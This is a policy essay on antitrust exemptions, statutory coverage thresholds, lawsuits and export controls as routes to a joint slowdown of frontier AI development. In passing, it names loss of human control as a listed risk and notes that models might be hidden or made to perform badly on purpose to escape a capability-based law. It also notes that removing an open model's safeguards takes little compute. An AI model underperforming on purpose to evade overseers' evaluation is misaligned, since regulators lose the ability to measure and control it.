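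Legal uncertainty may also be helping outsiders catch up. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. The companies that cannot safely agree to slow down therefore also hesitate to act together against this copying, which shortens followers' lag. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies' requests imply. That may well be true of testing and information sharing, but a joint delay is much harder to defend.

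Official guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement but would not protect them from private or state lawsuits. For example, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission declared in 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, but Congress still had to pass an exemption 20 months later.

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar exemption for AI in July 2026. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information about certain AI security risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks. The risks include help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and self-improvement that could lead to either.

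Companies that wanted to pause together would first have to send the Justice Department written notice naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of their action had another purpose.

That test could be hard to pass. A pause saves developers money and preserves their current ranking, so a plaintiff could argue that the leading developer wanted both. The companies might win only after years in court, but the bill is meant to spare them that uncertainty.

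The bill also makes an incomplete coalition easier to challenge in court. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the listed risks overall, and one of those risks is that China will develop AI in a way that threatens national security. If American companies agreed to pause for a year while Moonshot was six months behind, the government could argue that they were giving China the lead. A pause would be easier to defend if it were shorter than the time developers outside the agreement needed to catch up.

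Suppliers might benefit from the exemption too. The bill explicitly excludes boycotts and market division from its protection for sharing information, but not from its protection for agreements to delay. Chip makers that jointly refused to supply a holdout would normally risk an antitrust case, but under the bill they could argue that they were limiting the development of dangerous AI. A court would have to decide whether Congress had meant to allow such a refusal.

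Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, made a narrower proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would protect the exchange of information or help for "coordinating strategies" on delay, whereas the Senate bill also protects the resulting agreements. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Neither an American exemption nor American guidance would protect a company from a case under Article 101.

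### Would an exemption shelter the leaders?

Critics suspect that the companies want an antitrust exemption to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and the Trump administration has dismissed it as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

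According to Huamani, Amodei himself wanted the government only to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Conversations alone cannot delay models, so a coalition that wanted to hold them back would need something closer to the Senate bill.

Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption as well. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel from across the political spectrum rejected an exemption almost unanimously, though many members wanted official guidance. One panelist cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought companies had already shown they lacked the incentives to develop AI safely, and preferred regulation.

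A joint slowdown would protect the leaders from one another more than from newcomers. Suppose five companies each postpone a $10 billion training run by a year. Together they keep $50 billion for that year, whether or not the delay makes anyone safer, and customers who would have switched to a better model have less reason to leave. But a newcomer gains a year to catch up.

The leaders would be sheltered from competition if they also persuaded suppliers to refuse chips to newcomers, or set admission terms that small companies could not afford. Those measures would make a coalition more complete, so the critics' objection becomes stronger as the coalition becomes more effective. This is a good reason for a public authority to set the terms. An exemption could also require members to admit any developer on the same conditions and to publish their agreements. The Senate bill requires neither,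 and it would keep the notices to the Justice Department confidential.

Competition officials also doubt that rivalry is the problem. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top enforcer holds this view, while an American official wanted to hear more before judging safety collaborations. Competition can improve safeguards that customers notice and will pay for, but it does much less to prevent accidents that mostly harm people who aren't customers.

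### From who joins to who is covered

A statute binds the developers it covers, even those that would refuse to sign a voluntary agreement. Antitrust law also protects companies that lobby the government together, so Anthropic and Google could jointly ask Congress to impose a delay that they could not safely agree on between themselves. The difficulty is defining the covered developers so that the law includes every one close enough to the frontier to matter.

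Most existing definitions rely on the computing power used in training. For language models, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where active parameters are those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with nearly the same thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets its training-compute threshold ten times lower and has no revenue test. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so the placements below are partly estimates.

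| Law | Threshold | Probably above | Below, at least for the models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | DeepSeek (V3), Moonshot (Kimi K2), Mistral (Large 2), and Safe Superintelligence on revenue |
| RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can add other models | The same five and Mistral | DeepSeek (V3), Moonshot (Kimi K2) |

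California's SB 53, New York's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act do not limit how fast a developer may advance. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and all frontier developers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order a model withdrawn from the EU market.

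The penalties differ even more. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even so, SB 53 could make a voluntary promise harder to break. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a developer that included a 60-day waiting period in its framework would violate state law by ignoring it. Larsen and Dean propose using the same route for compute disclosures at first, then moving them to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial reports. A company could still rewrite its framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons, so rivals would see that it was abandoning the promise.

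A revenue test does not suit an agreement on delay, because a company with little revenue can still be at the technical frontier. California exempts small companies from publishing a safety framework to spare them paperwork, so Safe Superintelligence, which has no product or revenue, could train the strongest model in the world without having to publish one.

Compute thresholds have a similar weakness. DeepSeek built its near-frontier R1 on V3, which used only about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of serious risk. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then in two years a model as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation models would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. New York's legislature anticipated part of this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model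 at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

A fixed threshold will also cover a growing number of models behind the frontier. Grok 3 was the first known model above 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If legislators raise the threshold to exclude older or weaker models, they may also exempt an efficient follower, but lowering it will cover many harmless companies.

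A law meant to delay capabilities could cover any developer whose best model is within 12 months of the leader's on two independent tests, rather than any developer above a compute threshold. This would directly measure how far each developer trails the leader and include latecomers as they got closer. But developers might hide their best models or make them perform badly on purpose, so the agency would need access to unreleased models. A compute threshold could still help the agency decide which developers to examine.

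### The federal proposals

Several federal proposals were under discussion in December 2026, and they differ in whom they would reach.

| Proposal | Whom it would reach | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Banks's bill | Any companies that choose to use the exemption | Allows a joint delay but requires none |
| Amodei's five principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Would require waiting periods and safeguards before each capability threshold |
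| Bipartisan House discussion draft | The "most powerful frontier systems" | Promises accountability for their developers |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled chips over the internet | Would slow outsiders that rent compute |
| Chip Security Act | Exporters of advanced chips | Would make smuggled chips easier to trace |

The House draft would also extend the 2015 cybersecurity exemption through fiscal 2035, according to Roll Call. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, described the draft as a way to hold developers accountable "without smothering American innovation". Its sponsors released the draft for comment before introducing it, so its coverage may change.

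Of these proposals, only Amodei's principles would require American developers to slow down. Lifland and colleagues think the government could impose a slowdown almost immediately, for example by ordering companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective, but they don't think the government should wait for it.

Their preferred long-term rule would limit risk, for example to less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month. If five companies each stayed just within that limit for a year and their risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be 45 percent. With ten companies, it would be 70 percent. A safe limit would therefore have to be far lower, and the agency would have to divide an overall allowance among developers and reduce each share when a new developer appeared.

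The export-control bills fit the part of Amodei's plan that would hold China back from outside. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would cover the overseas rentals that current controls miss. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Neither bill would make a Chinese developer adopt safeguards, so they help with delay but do little for the other two aims.

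### A court order as a substitute

Public Citizen and other non-profits are trying to restrain AI developers without a new statute. On 12 November they asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal reported that month. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

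The five defendants are the same developers that would probably have to join a six-month delay. If the court granted the order, they could all stop without an agreement, which would remove the antitrust problem. But Microsoft, Amazon and Safe Superintelligence are not defendants and could carry on. A judge may also hesitate to settle national AI policy under a state law on business practices, and appeals could last longer than the lead that makes the order useful.

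Some of the companies now face lawsuits from subscribers, who argue that it is illegal for the companies to slow down together, and from non-profits, who argue that continuing development is illegal.

### Beyond the reach of a national law

A country can regulate foreign developers that sell to its residents. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a covered model on the European market, wherever the company is based. DeepSeek or Moonshot could respond by leaving that market and continuing to train in China. American legislation has the same limit, so even a perfect domestic law could not delay AI development worldwide by more than the time Chinese developers are behind.

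A law cannot recall open weights, though it can forbid new releases and stop cloud companies from hosting old ones. People who modify downloaded copies may also escape regulation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

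Companies could also move to avoid regulation. A developer that left California for Texas would still be subject to SB 53 while it did business in California, and one that left the United States would still be subject to any conditions on American sales. Training a model abroad and using it only for research, the kind of use that matters most for delay, would be a better escape because there would be no sales to regulate.

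An established developer would find it difficult to move abroad. Google cannot easily move its data centres, and the government could refuse export licences for the chips of any company that tried to leave. Founders who have not yet bought chips or hired staff could leave much more easily.
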